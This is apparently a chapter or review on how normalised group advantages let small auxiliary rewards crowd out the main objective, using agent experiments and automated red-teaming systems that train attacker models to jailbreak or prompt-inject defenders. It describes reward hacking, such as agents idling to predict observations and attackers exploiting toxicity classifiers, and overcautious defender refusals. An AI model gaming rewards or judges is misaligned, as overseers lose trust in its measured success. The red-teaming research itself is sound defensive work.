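Suppose the attacker uses both policies equally, and a group of eight contains four A prompts and four B prompts. In about 80% of groups, all eight fail. Fluency is then the only difference between the prompts, so each A prompt gets an advantage of −1 and each B prompt gets +1. In most of the other groups, a single A prompt succeeds, which raises the average advantage of the four A prompts to only about +0.38. Over all groups, the average advantage is −0.73 for A and +0.73 for B. The update therefore makes A, the better policy, less likely, and reducing the fluency weight further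 would barely change these numbers.

If the update subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, A's average advantage would be +0.02 and B's −0.02, which are small but have the right sign. The advantages also depend on the defender's strength. Against the original defender, A succeeds 20% of the time and B 2%, so only 38% of groups fail completely, and A's average advantage with the division is about −0.15.

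If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all the attempts in a group of G fail with probability (1 − p)^G. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with groups of eight, this happens 66% of the time when p is 5% and 92% of the time when p is 1%. Without a bonus, an all-fail group has no effect on the model, and some training methods discard such groups as wasted computation. With a bonus, they influence the model as much as any other group.

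### An agent rewarded for predicting what it will see

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) tested how such a bonus affects language-model agents. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, an agent has up to 50 steps to complete a task and earns 10 for success and 0 for failure. Wang also asked the agent to predict features of its next observation at each step, such as where it would be and whether it would see any objects. A program scored each prediction against the actual observation, and the agent earned a bonus of 0.1 times the change in this score since the previous step.

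The bonus resembles potential-based shaping, although Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem does not strictly apply because the score depends on the agent's own predictions. Intermediate changes in the score cancel, so an episode's total bonus lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Since success is worth 10, the bonus cannot outweigh a difference of more than two percentage points in success rate.

The study comprises 74 training runs on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. A few runs were unfinished when the paper appeared. Wang registered predictions in a public file before the results came in. Eleven runs kept both this reward and the usual normalisation throughout, in environments where the model could succeed at all, and all eleven collapsed. In ALFWorld, the agents ended up predicting their next observation almost perfectly while completing almost no tasks.

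The two larger models improved at first. The 4-billion-parameter agent reached 34.4% success at step 25 but fell to zero by step 85. Wang replayed a collapsed agent and found that it visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and usually repeated its previous action. It also made fewer invalid moves than the healthy agent. An agent that stays put can easily predict what it will see next. The paper takes its title from the "dark room problem", the puzzle of why a creature that seeks to avoid surprise doesn't just sit in the dark.

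Wang describes a feedback loop. When successes are rare, every attempt fails in many groups, and the update in those groups favours predictability. The agent drifts towards familiar situations and succeeds less often, which produces more all-fail groups. In two runs with larger groups, Wang measured the share of all-fail groups. It rose to 100% and stayed there, while in healthy runs it fell to about 25%.

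The small total bonus gave no protection because Wang's software normalised individual steps, pooling up to 200 of them from the four attempts in a group. The changes in prediction score cancel over an episode but still vary from step to step. A larger pool also allows more extreme advantages, since the limit for n values is √(n − 1), about 1.7 for four values and 14 for 200.

Wang's invariance proposition is the cancellation shown above, but agents also receive a penalty of 0.1 for an invalid action, so failed attempts can differ in their penalties as well as their bonuses. The bonus weight matters only when the bonuses and penalties vary by similar amounts. If the bonuses vary much more, the weight cancels, and if the penalties vary much more, they determine the advantages.

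Training collapsed at bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, with success rates of 1.0%, 0.0% and 1.0% in checks during training. The advantages in all-fail groups reached about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend over a tenfold change in weight. This fits the proposition but does not prove that the bonus was responsible, because penalties would also hide the effect of the weight. Wang did not record how much the bonus and the penalties each contributed to the spread. Better evidence is that none of the agents trained with the same penalty but no bonus collapsed.

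### Which changes prevented the collapse

Wang tested many of the final models on the same 140 games. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, from runs with the same random seed:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 42.9% |
| Bonus | 0.7% |
| Bonus, all-fail groups dropped | 40.7% |
| Bonus, no division by the spread | 52.9% |
| No bonus, no division by the spread | 57.9% |
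| Extra training pass, no bonus | 48.6% |
| Auxiliary loss, true observations | 68.6% |
| Auxiliary loss, shuffled observations | 81.4% |
| Auxiliary loss, random words | 87.1% |

Each figure has a margin of error of up to about eight points, and three runs without the bonus ranged from 40.7% to 48.6%. The fall from 42.9% to 0.7% is far outside that range. It meets the definition of crowding out because prediction accuracy rose at the same time.

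Removing the division restored success to at least the original level. The prediction reward still did not help, however, since training without the division did slightly better with no bonus. Tests of other algorithms also suggest that the division caused the problem. GiGPO, which still divides by the spread within a group, collapsed. PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE++ do not divide by it, and they trained with the same bonus without collapsing.

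Wang also tried lowering the bonus's weight to zero during training. With a slow schedule, the agent's performance began to fall while the weight was still about 0.068, and success reached zero by about step 85. The agent did not recover during about 30 further steps with the weight below 0.01. A faster schedule that finished during the early period of improvement avoided the collapse and ended at 40.1%, compared with 49.5% for training without the bonus in the same kind of check.

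Removing the division after the collapse did not help. When Wang resumed training from a collapsed model without it, success was 0% in all 11 checks over the next 50 steps. By then the agent failed every task and predicted almost perfectly, so neither reward provided a signal for changing its behavior.

The last three rows of the table instead use the predictions in an auxiliary loss, a separate part of training that directly raises the probability of some target text. Its weight therefore never passes through the advantage formula. With the true next observation as the target, all three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model ended above the matching runs without the loss. But shuffled observations and random words, which teach the agent nothing about its surroundings, worked at least as well at both seeds where Wang tested them. The benefit seems to come from additional training on formatted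 text, whatever its content.

An auxiliary loss is also an unreliable remedy. With the true observations and the 8-billion-parameter model, two of three runs collapsed to zero and the third reached 85.0%. Halving the weight prevented the collapse in one of the two failed seeds. In another environment, one run finished slightly above ordinary training and another finished 14 points below it.

### The variance criterion

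The other environment was WebShop, where an agent searches an online shop and earns a score between 0 and 1 for how well its chosen product matches a request. Because the scores are graded, strict all-fail groups do not form, but the prediction reward still caused a collapse. Adding it cut success from 60.4% to 1.0% in a shop with 1,000 products, and from 29.2% to 0.5% in a shop with more than a million. Removing the division in the small shop restored success to 59.4%.

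Under Wang's variance criterion, a bonus is dangerous when it varies within groups while the main reward varies little or not at all. All-fail groups are only the extreme case. The size of the bonus does not matter by itself, since a bonus that becomes constant stops affecting the update.

Wang tested the criterion with other bonuses. When the agent was rewarded for reporting confidence, it soon always reported full confidence, so the bonus stopped varying and training did not collapse. Wang predicted that a reward for improving its predictions would also be safe, because it should fade once there was nothing left to improve. Instead, accuracy levelled off at 0.92 and kept fluctuating, so the reward kept varying, and the final success rate was 32.1%. A reward for accurate recall also kept varying but did no clear damage, with a final success rate of 44.3%.

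A random bonus with the same variance as the prediction reward cut success to 23.4%, less than half the rate without it, but never to zero. Wang concludes that a complete collapse also requires a bonus that the agent can control. The rewards for improvement and recall met both conditions without causing a complete collapse, so the conditions are not sufficient. Wang extended the criterion to cover the whole course of training after seeing these two results, so they are not independent support for it.

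The study has a single author, uses one family of models and runs most of its experimental arms only once. Its tasks are single-agent, so nothing in the environment adapts to the agent's behaviour. The cancellation follows from the formula wherever its conditions hold, but these experiments cannot show how often it leads to collapse in other kinds of training.

### The same effect in single responses

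Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, found a similar collapse in a setting closer to simple red teaming, where each attempt is one response. A 1.5-billion-parameter model made a group of five attempts at each grade-school mathematics problem. A correct answer scored 1, and every answer, right or wrong, lost up to 0.3 depending on its length. When all five answers were wrong, the shortest therefore scored highest.

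In four runs, accuracy fell from about 72% to an average of 8% after 40 steps, and responses shrank to between 3 and 18 tokens. Ignoring groups whose answers were all right or all wrong gave 75% accuracy with the same penalty. Removing the division gave 72% in a single run. Penalties of up to 0.1 and 0.5 also caused a collapse. A larger model that could already solve 91% of the problems had at most one group with only wrong answers in each sampled batch of 32, so the penalty could rarely dominate the learning signal.

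Ignoring these groups works only if the program identifies them by their outcomes. When Yu's program instead looked for groups with identical total rewards, it missed nearly every all-fail group, because the length penalty made the totals within each group differ. Accuracy then ended at 4%.

The type of bonus also mattered. One run with a format bonus ended at 74.5%, and one that favoured long wrong answers ended at 73.6%. Yu suggests that a bonus is most destructive when the easiest way to earn it prevents the model from doing the task. A one-word response is too short to include a solution, whereas a long or well-formatted response can still contain one.

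If the bonus is added after normalisation, its weight still controls how strongly it affects training. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, added a score for intermediate steps directly to the normalised advantage. Accuracy stayed within three points of ordinary training with weights between 0.25 and 1, but fell 12.4 points below it with a weight of 5. A designer using this method can make a harmful bonus safer by reducing its weight.

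### Bonuses that fade or measure real progress

Format rewards often stop varying early. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trained a model on mathematics with a reward for format alone. For about 15 steps it improved as much as a model rewarded for correct answers, but then hardly improved further, even after 100 steps. This suggests that models learn the format quickly. Once every response follows the template, the format reward adds the same amount to each and has no effect on the advantages. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, extend their analysis of correctness rewards to any added reward that settles to a constant.

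Before then, even a tiny format reward can have a strong effect. If all four attempts fail and one also breaks the template, that attempt gets an advantage of −1.73, whatever the format reward's weight. This is usually what the designer wants, since a model can follow a template without giving up on the task.

A bonus can also be useful because it takes over all-fail groups. Hu and colleagues built computing tasks from a hidden correct solution, which lets a program measure how much of the work an agent has completed. They add this progress score to the reward with a weight of 0.25. In an all-fail group the weight cancels as usual, and the update favours the attempts that got furthest. An automatic check also confirms that 14 ways of gaming the score earn nothing. Their 27-billion-parameter agent raised its rate of solving tasks within five attempts by 65%, although this gain comes from the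 whole training method, not the bonus alone. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) likewise uses the share of subgoals completed to tell failed attempts apart in self-play.

When every attempt succeeds, the bonus only affects which successful attempts training favors. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, had a small model answer math problems repeatedly and treated the most common answer as correct. They gave responses with that answer a bonus or penalty of at most 0.05, based on how the model's uncertainty varied through the text. The weight nearly cancels when all the responses agree, but average accuracy was still 2.08 points higher than with the same training without the bonus. Responses can agree on a wrong answer, so this is a less certain example than one with an answer key.

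### Why a strong opponent may create the problem

A strong opponent produces groups in which every attempt fails, and the cancellation occurs in such groups. This suggests that adversarial training is especially prone to the problem, but no published experiment appears to have tested this directly in attacker or debater training.

All-fail groups can become more common as the defender improves. If an attacker uses policy A in groups of eight, all eight attempts fail in 17% of groups against the original defender and in 66% against the improved one. The attacker may then learn to write fluently instead of learning to attack, so it succeeds even less often and produces more all-fail groups. A weak attacker could cause a similar problem for the defender, because if every answer in a group is equally safe, any other reward that varies determines the update.

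The comparison with Wang's agents is imperfect. Their advantages reached 9, while an attacker that writes one prompt per attempt in groups of eight cannot have an advantage above about 2.65. But small groups don't prevent collapse, since Yu's model collapsed with groups of five. A KL penalty may also limit how far the attacker drifts from its starting model, and a fluent prompt can still be a good attack. By Yu's reasoning, the danger is greatest when the easiest way to write fluently is to abandon the attack and ask a polite, harmless question.

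Existing red-teaming systems differ in ways that affect the risk of a small bonus taking over. Bullwinkel and colleagues normalise each reward separately, using a method from *GDPO* (2026), so the weights still control how much each reward counts relative to the others. When every attempt in a group fails, though, the prompt-quality reward still supplies all the variation, as they intend. Their judge also gives graded scores, which can distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. They train the attacker alone before letting the defender adapt.

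Liu and colleagues' self-play system uses REINFORCE++, which normalises over the whole batch and did not fail in Wang's one test of it with the prediction reward. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable for training an attacker and defender together and chose another method. That instability could have other causes, so it is weak evidence for the mechanism.

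*PISmith* (2026) trains attackers to get past defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. While successes are rare, it gives them extra weight and encourages more varied attempts. The extra weight cannot help in a group with no successes, but the method encourages variety through a separate loss, so normalisation does not cancel that loss's weight.

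Exact ties should be less common in debate, where the reward is a share of eight votes. If one of four critiques wins a single vote and the others win none, the votes alone have a standard deviation of about 0.054, which is 24 times the spread from the fluency bonus in the opening example. The votes would therefore dominate the update, although a single vote might reflect only the judge's inconsistency. Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters with a proprietary algorithm, so their results do not show whether normalisation amplified the format and length penalties when the votes were tied.

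## Fluency, novelty and helpfulness rewards in automated red teaming

An attacker trained only to succeed finds something that works and repeats it, as the first such system did in 2022. Later researchers rebuilt that attacker as a baseline and measured the repetition. The baseline in *DiveR-CT* succeeded with 88.5% of its prompts, but the number of different two-word sequences in them was only 2.8% of the total. Beutel and colleagues trained another baseline against GPT-4 Turbo, and it succeeded 96% of the time with a diversity score of 0.02. Without this training, the same attacker model succeeded 1% of the time with a diversity score of 0.24.

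In these runs, optimizing for success reduces diversity, while added rewards can cause the opposite failure. A red team wants to find many different failures, so a lower success rate does not always mean a worse attacker. An attacker that succeeds 96% of the time with one trick has found about one failure. If a novelty reward lowers the rate to 86% but the attacker now uses a dozen tricks, the reward has helped the main objective. It does harm when the attacker writes varied prompts that no longer make the defender fail.

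### The curiosity reward, term by term

Hong and colleagues call their method curiosity-driven red teaming. The attacker's reward is a sum of six terms when the defender is a model that follows instructions:

| Term | Weight | What earns more reward |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1 | A classifier gives the defender's answer a higher probability of being toxic |
| Gibberish penalty | 1 | A second classifier finds the prompt less like gibberish |
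| KL penalty | 0.001 | The attacker stays closer to ordinary GPT-2 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.01 | The attacker writes prompts to which it gave a low probability |
| Novelty of wording | 1 | The prompt shares fewer word sequences with earlier prompts |
| Novelty of meaning | 1 | The prompt's embedding is less similar to those of earlier prompts |

The weights are hard to compare because the terms have different ranges. Toxicity and each of the two novelty terms can vary by about 1, so the novelty terms together can change the reward twice as much as toxicity can. The entropy bonus has a small weight but a wide range. A prompt of 20 tokens, each with a probability of about 8%, has a log-probability of about −50. With a weight of 0.01, it gets a bonus of 0.5. With a weight of 1, it would get 50, while the most toxic possible answer adds only 1. When Hong and colleagues tried an entropy weight of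 1, the share of successful prompts fell considerably. Smaller weights made little difference.

At the chosen weights, the novelty and entropy bonuses did not visibly reduce the success rate of the attacker, a GPT-2 model with 137 million parameters. When the task was to continue film reviews, it drew out toxic text about as often as an attacker trained without the bonuses, and its prompts were much more varied. Against two instruction-following models, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, it succeeded more often than the attacker without the bonuses. Hong and colleagues suggest that successful prompts are harder to find in the instruction-following task, so an attacker that explores more finds more of them.

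The effect of a diversity reward also depends on what it measures. Hong and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that rewards the attacker for drawing out diverse answers. Against the instruction-following models, the earlier method's attacker succeeded about as often as theirs, but it kept sending similar prompts. The models' answers to those prompts varied enough that the attacker could earn the reward without finding new attacks.

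Raising the weight of the KL penalty made the prompts more diverse but less successful, and no weight gave both high success and high diversity, so the penalty could not replace the novelty rewards. Hong and colleagues warn that the novelty weights need tuning to keep novelty from dominating, and that the right values may depend on the model or task, though they used the same weights in all their experiments.

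Those experiments included one much better-defended model, Llama-2-7b-chat. The attacker found 196 prompts whose answers the classifier rated as toxic, or about 0.5% of 40,000 prompts if the run was as long as those against the other instruction-following models. Sixteen people wrote 100 prompts between them and found none. There was no matching run without the bonuses, so it is unclear whether the bonuses helped.

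It is also unclear how many of the 196 were real failures. The examples in the main text are innocent questions about topics like careers and sport, and the defender's answers are confused rather than harmful. Yet the classifier gave one of these answers a 94% probability of being toxic. A novelty reward encourages an attacker to try unusual prompts, some of which will expose errors in the classifier instead of the defender.

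### What fixed weights cost

*DiveR-CT* tested the curiosity reward with three weights on toxicity. Lowering this weight while keeping the others fixed has the same effect on the balance between toxicity and the bonuses as raising all the bonuses. The attacker and defender were both versions of GPT2-alpaca, and each result is an average over three runs. The table also includes the paper's own method, which replaces the weight on success with a threshold.

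| Attacker | Setting | Success rate | Different two-word sequences, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | – | 88.5% | 2.8% |
| Curiosity | Weight 1.0 | 86.8% | 19.4% |
| Curiosity | Weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 34.2% |
| Curiosity | Weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 35.4% |
| Threshold | 0.9 | 86.9% | 32.6% |
| Threshold | 0.7 | 68.6% | 34.3% |
| Threshold | 0.5 | 48.5% | 36.1% |

A weight of 1.0 gave a very good trade-off. The attacker with the curiosity bonuses succeeded only slightly less often than the one trained on success alone, and its wording was about seven times as varied. Reducing the weight to 0.4 lowered the success rate by another 18 points and increased variety considerably.

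The step from 0.4 to 0.3 lowered the attacker's success rate by 25 points, a loss of over a third of its successes. The share of different two-word sequences barely changed. Another measure of varied wording rose from 0.56 to 0.77, but neither measure of varied meaning rose, so this small adjustment would not have helped a designer who wanted to cover more kinds of attack.

The same weight can also have a different effect if another reward changes. When the experimenters kept the weight on toxicity at 0.4 but replaced the novelty-of-meaning reward with one that is harder to exhaust, the new reward competed more strongly with toxicity. Success fell from 69.2% to 48.1%, and all four main measures of diversity rose.

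The experimenters then used stronger defenders, Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the toxicity weight back at 1.0. The curiosity attacker's success rate dropped sharply, though the paper only plots the drop and doesn't state its size. *DiveR-CT* says the method gave up success to maintain diversity. The attacker trained on success alone had a much higher success rate, and the experimenters had to set their own method's threshold at 0.6 to match it.

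This comparison nearly meets the definition of crowding out. The two attackers had the same amount of training and the same weight on success, but the one with the bonuses was more diverse and less successful. The result also fits the two-attacker example, in which a stronger defender makes success rarer but leaves the auxiliary reward as easy to get as before. However, the curiosity attacker had several additional rewards, so the experiment does not show which of them was responsible.

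The success rates also came from the classifier used to train the attackers, and its verdicts on Llama's responses look unreliable. In one published example, the attacker trained on success alone keeps sending the same question, Llama 2 declines to answer, and the classifier gives the refusal a 79% probability of being toxic. Some of the success that the bonuses displaced may therefore have come from exploiting the classifier's errors. Scoring Llama's responses with a second classifier would settle this, but the paper tested a second classifier against the GPT-2 defender instead.

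### Success and fluency as thresholds

*DiveR-CT* requires attacks to be sufficiently successful and fluent, and beyond that rewards the attacker for diversity. An attacker that maximises toxicity would keep trying to raise an answer's toxicity score from 0.83 to 0.96, even though a red team has little reason to prefer the higher score, especially when it comes from an imperfect classifier.

The attacker maximises the novelty and entropy rewards, less a KL penalty, subject to two requirements. Its average toxicity score must reach a chosen threshold, such as 0.7, and its prompts must be clean enough for the gibberish classifier. Each requirement has a constraint weight, λ, which rises while the requirement is unmet and falls once it is met. The update uses

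A = (A_diversity + λ_success·A_success + λ_fluency·A_fluency) / (1 + λ_success + λ_fluency)

Here A_diversity is the combined advantage from the novelty, entropy and KL terms. Both constraint weights start at 1, so diversity, success and fluency each start with a third of the influence. If λ_success rises to its maximum of 10 while λ_fluency stays at 1, success has 10/12 of the influence, or 83%, and diversity has 8%. As the attacker improves, λ_success falls and diversity's share rises again.

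In one run that *DiveR-CT* plots, the weight λ_success quickly reached its maximum and stayed there for about the first 200 steps, so the attacker spent its early training mostly learning to attack, without a preset schedule. Later the weight and the success score rose and fell in waves, with the weight lagging slightly. Such instability would be worrying in a model meant for deployment, but the paper argues that it may help here because the goal is to collect prompts, and each wave may push the attacker towards new topics.

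The table shows that success rates were close to the thresholds, at 86.9%, 68.6% and 48.5% for thresholds of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. At the highest level of success, the threshold method's prompts had much more varied wording than the curiosity attacker's. At the two lower levels, the two methods had nearly equal shares of different two-word sequences, but the threshold method scored 0.96 and 0.97 on the measure that rose from 0.56 to 0.77 for the curiosity attacker. Its prompts also varied more in meaning, scoring 0.123 on one measure at the middle level, compared with 0.084 for the curiosity attacker.

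The threshold method also succeeded more often than the curiosity attacker against both Llama models, and its prompts were generally more diverse. The experimenters then rescored the prompts for the GPT-2 defender with a classifier not used in training. The attacker trained on success alone lost much of its apparent success, while the threshold method kept more of its success than the other methods did at similar success levels. This suggests that an attacker exploits the judge less when it gains nothing from pushing the score ever higher.

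One limitation is that the threshold applies to the average score. An attacker could meet a threshold of 0.5 if half its prompts succeed fully and the other half fail completely but collect novelty reward. The red team can filter out the failures afterwards, but it has still spent compute generating them.

Rewarding fluency did little harm in these experiments. When the attacker maximised fluency instead of meeting a threshold, its success rate was 68.1% rather than 68.6%, and its diversity was slightly lower. Hong and colleagues also found that the reward for avoiding gibberish was easy to earn, and every method soon wrote mostly readable prompts. The reward then has little effect on training, like a format reward that every response earns. A style reward that always leaves room for improvement might behave quite differently.

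### Making novelty harder to exploit

*DiveR-CT* also changes the novelty reward. The curiosity method compares the meaning of each prompt with the average of all earlier prompts. After 50,000 prompts, one more prompt changes this average by at most 2/50,001, or about 0.00004. An attacker that finds a very unusual prompt can therefore send near-copies of it many times and keep almost the full reward, which falls very slowly with repetition.

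The revised reward compares a prompt only with the 16 most similar earlier ones, so the size of the history no longer matters. The first copy of a prompt already has one near-identical neighbour, and after 16 copies all the neighbours are near-identical and the reward is close to its minimum. The attacker therefore has to keep generating prompts that differ from its earlier ones to earn the bonus.

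The method combines a revised novelty reward with thresholds. To separate their effects, one experiment added only the revised reward to the curiosity method and compared attackers with success rates between 44% and 49%. On one measure of semantic diversity, the original curiosity method scored 0.083, the version with the revised reward 0.102, and the full threshold method 0.128. The revised reward therefore accounts for less than half of the improvement, and the thresholds seem to account for the rest.

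### Choosing the goals before training the attacker

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI get much of the variety in their attacks from outside the reward. A language model first writes many varied goals, or derives them from an existing collection of red-teaming prompts. For each goal, it also writes a yes-or-no question for a judge about whether the defender's response achieved the goal. The attacker receives one goal at a time with an example prompt. These prompts are varied but usually ineffective, and the attacker learns to make them work.

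The attacker makes several attempts at each goal, and its reward is a product:

R = success × similarity × diversity × length

The similarity term keeps the first attempt close to the example. From the second attempt onwards, the diversity term rewards the attacker for differing from its earlier attempts. In one version, the researchers remove the part of each embedding that reflects the goals, so the diversity term mainly measures style. They scale the length term to between 0.5 and 1 because it has lower priority and a factor near zero would hurt training. An overlong prompt can therefore lose at most half its reward.

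When the reward multiplies the scores for success, similarity and length, a first attempt that scores 0.05 on success and 1 on the other two earns only 0.05. Adding the scores would give it 2.05 out of 3. Multiplication therefore removes the easiest way for a bonus to crowd out success, which is to reward an attacker that fails.

When the reward is the success score multiplied by similarity, a weak attack that stays close to its example can earn more than a strong one that strays from it. For instance, an attempt with a success score of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.2 earns 0.18, while one with a success score of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.9 earns 0.27.

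The researchers trained attackers to make GPT-4 Turbo violate its safety policies. These are averages over ten attempts at each test goal, with three training runs for each method that involved training:

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Success and length only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
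| Goals and similarity | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Several attempts, overall diversity rewarded | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Several attempts, diversity of style rewarded | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Varied goals and the similarity reward raised overall diversity from 0.02 to 0.11 and lowered the success rate by 7 points. Rewarding stylistic diversity raised it from 0.31 to 0.48 and lowered the success rate by another 10 points. Success rates varied between runs by about 13 points for the last method and 42 for curiosity, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The curiosity attacker succeeded often on its first attempt at each goal but less often on later attempts.

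In a second task, the attacker hid instructions in text that the defender was reading. The attacker succeeded 42% of the time with the reward for overall diversity and 32% without it, although the runs again varied a lot. The same kind of reward can apparently help in one task and hurt slightly in another.

### A displacement inside the success reward

The success rates in the table come from a general moderation classifier, which checks whether the defender's answer is unsafe in any way. During training, the success reward for the attackers with goals was the average of this classifier's score and the yes-or-no judge's score for the specific goal. An attacker could therefore receive half the success reward for an answer that was clearly unsafe but unrelated to the goal.

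Beutel and colleagues report that the attackers often optimised the moderation score and largely ignored the goal. The attacker trained with goals and similarity succeeded 15% of the time when judged by the specific goals, but 89% of the time when judged by the moderation classifier. The curiosity attacker, which had no reward for the goals, met them 1% of the time.

The attackers that made several attempts and earned a diversity reward achieved the specific goal only 3% of the time. Their general success rates were still 86% and 79%, so a designer who looked only at those would have seen a small drop in success in exchange for more diversity. If the main objective is to test whether an attacker can make the defender do the specific thing requested, most of the remaining success was lost.

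One possible reason is that the similarity reward applies only to the first attempt. After that, the attacker is rewarded for differing from its earlier attempts, and only the poorly optimised half of the success reward ties it to the goal. The experiments do not test this explanation, and training on several attempts also changed more than the reward. The pattern is worrying because the usual measure of success does not detect it.

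The prompt-injection task did not have this problem because the yes-or-no judge supplied the whole success reward. Beutel and colleagues note that multiplying the two success scores would change how the attacker learns. With multiplication, an unsafe answer that missed the goal would have received almost no reward, but success would also have been rarer at the start.

### Comparing the methods on equal terms

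Small differences in implementation can change the results of reinforcement learning, which makes comparisons between papers risky. *RedRFT* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore reimplemented five methods with the same training algorithm, including an attacker trained on success alone, the curiosity method and a version of the method from *DiveR-CT*. The study excluded gibberish prompts from the results. It also recalculated the diversity of every prompt at the end of training, because a prompt written early has few earlier prompts to resemble, so its novelty score at the time can be misleadingly high.

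Zheng and colleagues found that methods with a fluency threshold generally did better than those without one, but no method scored above 0.5 on their combined measure of toxicity and diversity. Their version of *DiveR-CT* applies a threshold only to gibberish, still maximises toxicity, and keeps the nearest-neighbour novelty reward. We therefore cannot tell from its advantage over the curiosity method how much the threshold contributed.

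They also conclude that the KL penalty and LoRA, a technique that limits training to a small set of added parameters, are both necessary. But removing the KL penalty alone made little difference to the curiosity attacker, while removing both made it much worse. These results suggest only that an attacker needs something to keep it from drifting too far, which need not be a reward. The attacker and defender were both GPT-2, so the benchmark provides little evidence about well-defended models.

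The combined measure multiplies toxicity by diversity, which makes sense if a red team wants both, but the product doesn't show whether one has risen at the other's expense. An attacker that succeeds 80% of the time with an average diversity of 0.2 gets the same score as one that succeeds 40% of the time with a diversity of 0.4, so detecting crowding out requires seeing the two numbers separately.

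### Different words for the same topic

Attack prompts can become more varied in wording without covering more topics. *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measures topic variety using embeddings from a model trained to classify harmful content. In its tests against GPT-4o, an attacker trained on success alone scored 14.6 for varied wording and 2.1 for varied topics. A method that also rewarded the use of unfamiliar tokens scored 20.9 for wording but only 1.1 for topics.

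Across the existing methods, topic diversity fell as success rose, while diversity of wording and sentences had no clear relationship with success. Finding new topics is harder because an attacker has to abandon what it has learned about an old one. It can earn a novelty reward more easily by rewording a successful prompt, which may still work just as well.

*RedTopic* combines toxicity and topic diversity in its reward with a harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which stays low if either score is low. A prompt with a toxicity of 0.05 and a topic diversity of 0.9 gets about 0.09, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.475. The method then takes the harmonic mean of this result and a consistency score, which rewards the attacker for drawing out answers that fit a realistic context.

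Novelty of wording works more like a threshold. If the combined novelty score is above 0.4, the attacker keeps the whole reward. Otherwise, the reward is multiplied by the score, so an attacker just below the threshold keeps only 40% of it. Above the threshold, the attacker gains nothing by making the wording more unusual.

Ding and colleagues tested alternatives to this design. When they optimised the rewards separately, diversity dominated toxicity and fluency. When they combined all six scores in one harmonic mean, training favoured the easier ones. Removing the consistency score raised the success rate but reduced the variety of topics. The two setups differed only in this auxiliary reward, so the comparison is good evidence that it reduced success, though it also provided the topic diversity the designers wanted.

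Their clearest evidence about fluency comes from another comparison, which kept the gibberish score out of the combined reward and made it a separate objective. With PPO, the standard algorithm, the attacker quickly exploited this easier score. It then failed to improve the combined reward whenever doing so meant giving up some fluency, and the final result depended heavily on where training had first settled. A version that normalised each objective separately kept exploring and found prompts that did well on the combined reward, even if they were somewhat less fluent.

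The fluency bonus caused the same displacement in this real attacker as in the earlier invented examples. However, the experiment compares two algorithms rather than training with and without a fluency reward. It shows that an easy reward can hold an attacker back, but not that the attacker would have been better without a fluency reward. Ding and colleagues added the reward because the attacker might otherwise have collapsed into gibberish.

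### When the defender learns too

All the attackers above faced a fixed defender. In Self-RedTeam, a self-play system built by Liu and colleagues, the defender learns too. A tactic stops earning reward once the defender learns to block it, which creates some of the pressure to vary attacks that a novelty reward would otherwise have to provide. The self-play attacker relied much less on any one tactic than an attacker trained against a fixed defender.

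A novelty bonus can reward an attacker for a new prompt that fails. Pressure from the defender avoids this, because a new tactic benefits the attacker only if it beats the defender. This pressure lasts only while the defender keeps learning, and it favours whatever the defender has not yet blocked. It does not guarantee broad coverage of topics.

Any remaining fixed bonus is also riskier when the defender learns, because attacks may become harder within a single run, much as they did between GPT-2 and the Llama models. Liu and colleagues limit this risk by restricting their additional rewards to format and preserved intent, since an attacker gains nothing more from these once it has satisfied them.

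Bullwinkel and colleagues reward the quality of the attacker's prompts, including their coherence, because success is rare at first. They multiply the scores, so a fluent prompt that strays from the objective gets almost no reward. For example, if a prompt scores 0.95 for coherence, 0.9 for following the assigned strategy and 0.05 for staying faithful to the objective, the product is about 0.04, whereas the average would be 0.63.

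This matters most when every attack in a group fails and the quality reward decides the update. The attacker would learn to write more polished failures with an ordinary fluency bonus, but with the product it should at least learn to aim them at the right target. The product excludes irrelevant prompts, but a coherent, on-target prompt can still have no chance of working, and only the contest reward distinguishes strong attacks from weak ones.

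### Helpfulness on the defender's side

Improving a defender's safety can reduce its helpfulness, and vice versa. In Liu and colleagues' largest model, self-play alone improved safety but worsened ordinary instruction-following. With supervised training on ordinary conversations added, the model kept about 79% of its safety improvement and was no less helpful than the original model on the instruction-following test.

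Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the model will be used. A helpfulness reward might give a different result from this separate training loss. The loss kept training the defender on ordinary conversation regardless of how good the attacker was, whereas the effect of a reward depends on how much safety varies between the defender's answers.

Needless refusal is a narrower problem than general unhelpfulness, and adversarial training can target it directly. Liu et al. and Paulus et al. reward the attacker when the defender refuses a harmless request. An overcautious defender is then easy to exploit, and it loses reward until it becomes less cautious. With a fixed helpfulness bonus, no attacker is rewarded for finding the requests that the defender is most likely to get wrong.

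Paulus and colleagues' defender became both more helpful and harder to attack, which is encouraging evidence that the trade-off between the two comes partly from the reward design. Some trade-off remains, because some requests are ambiguous and a defender that answers more of them will sometimes answer a harmful one.

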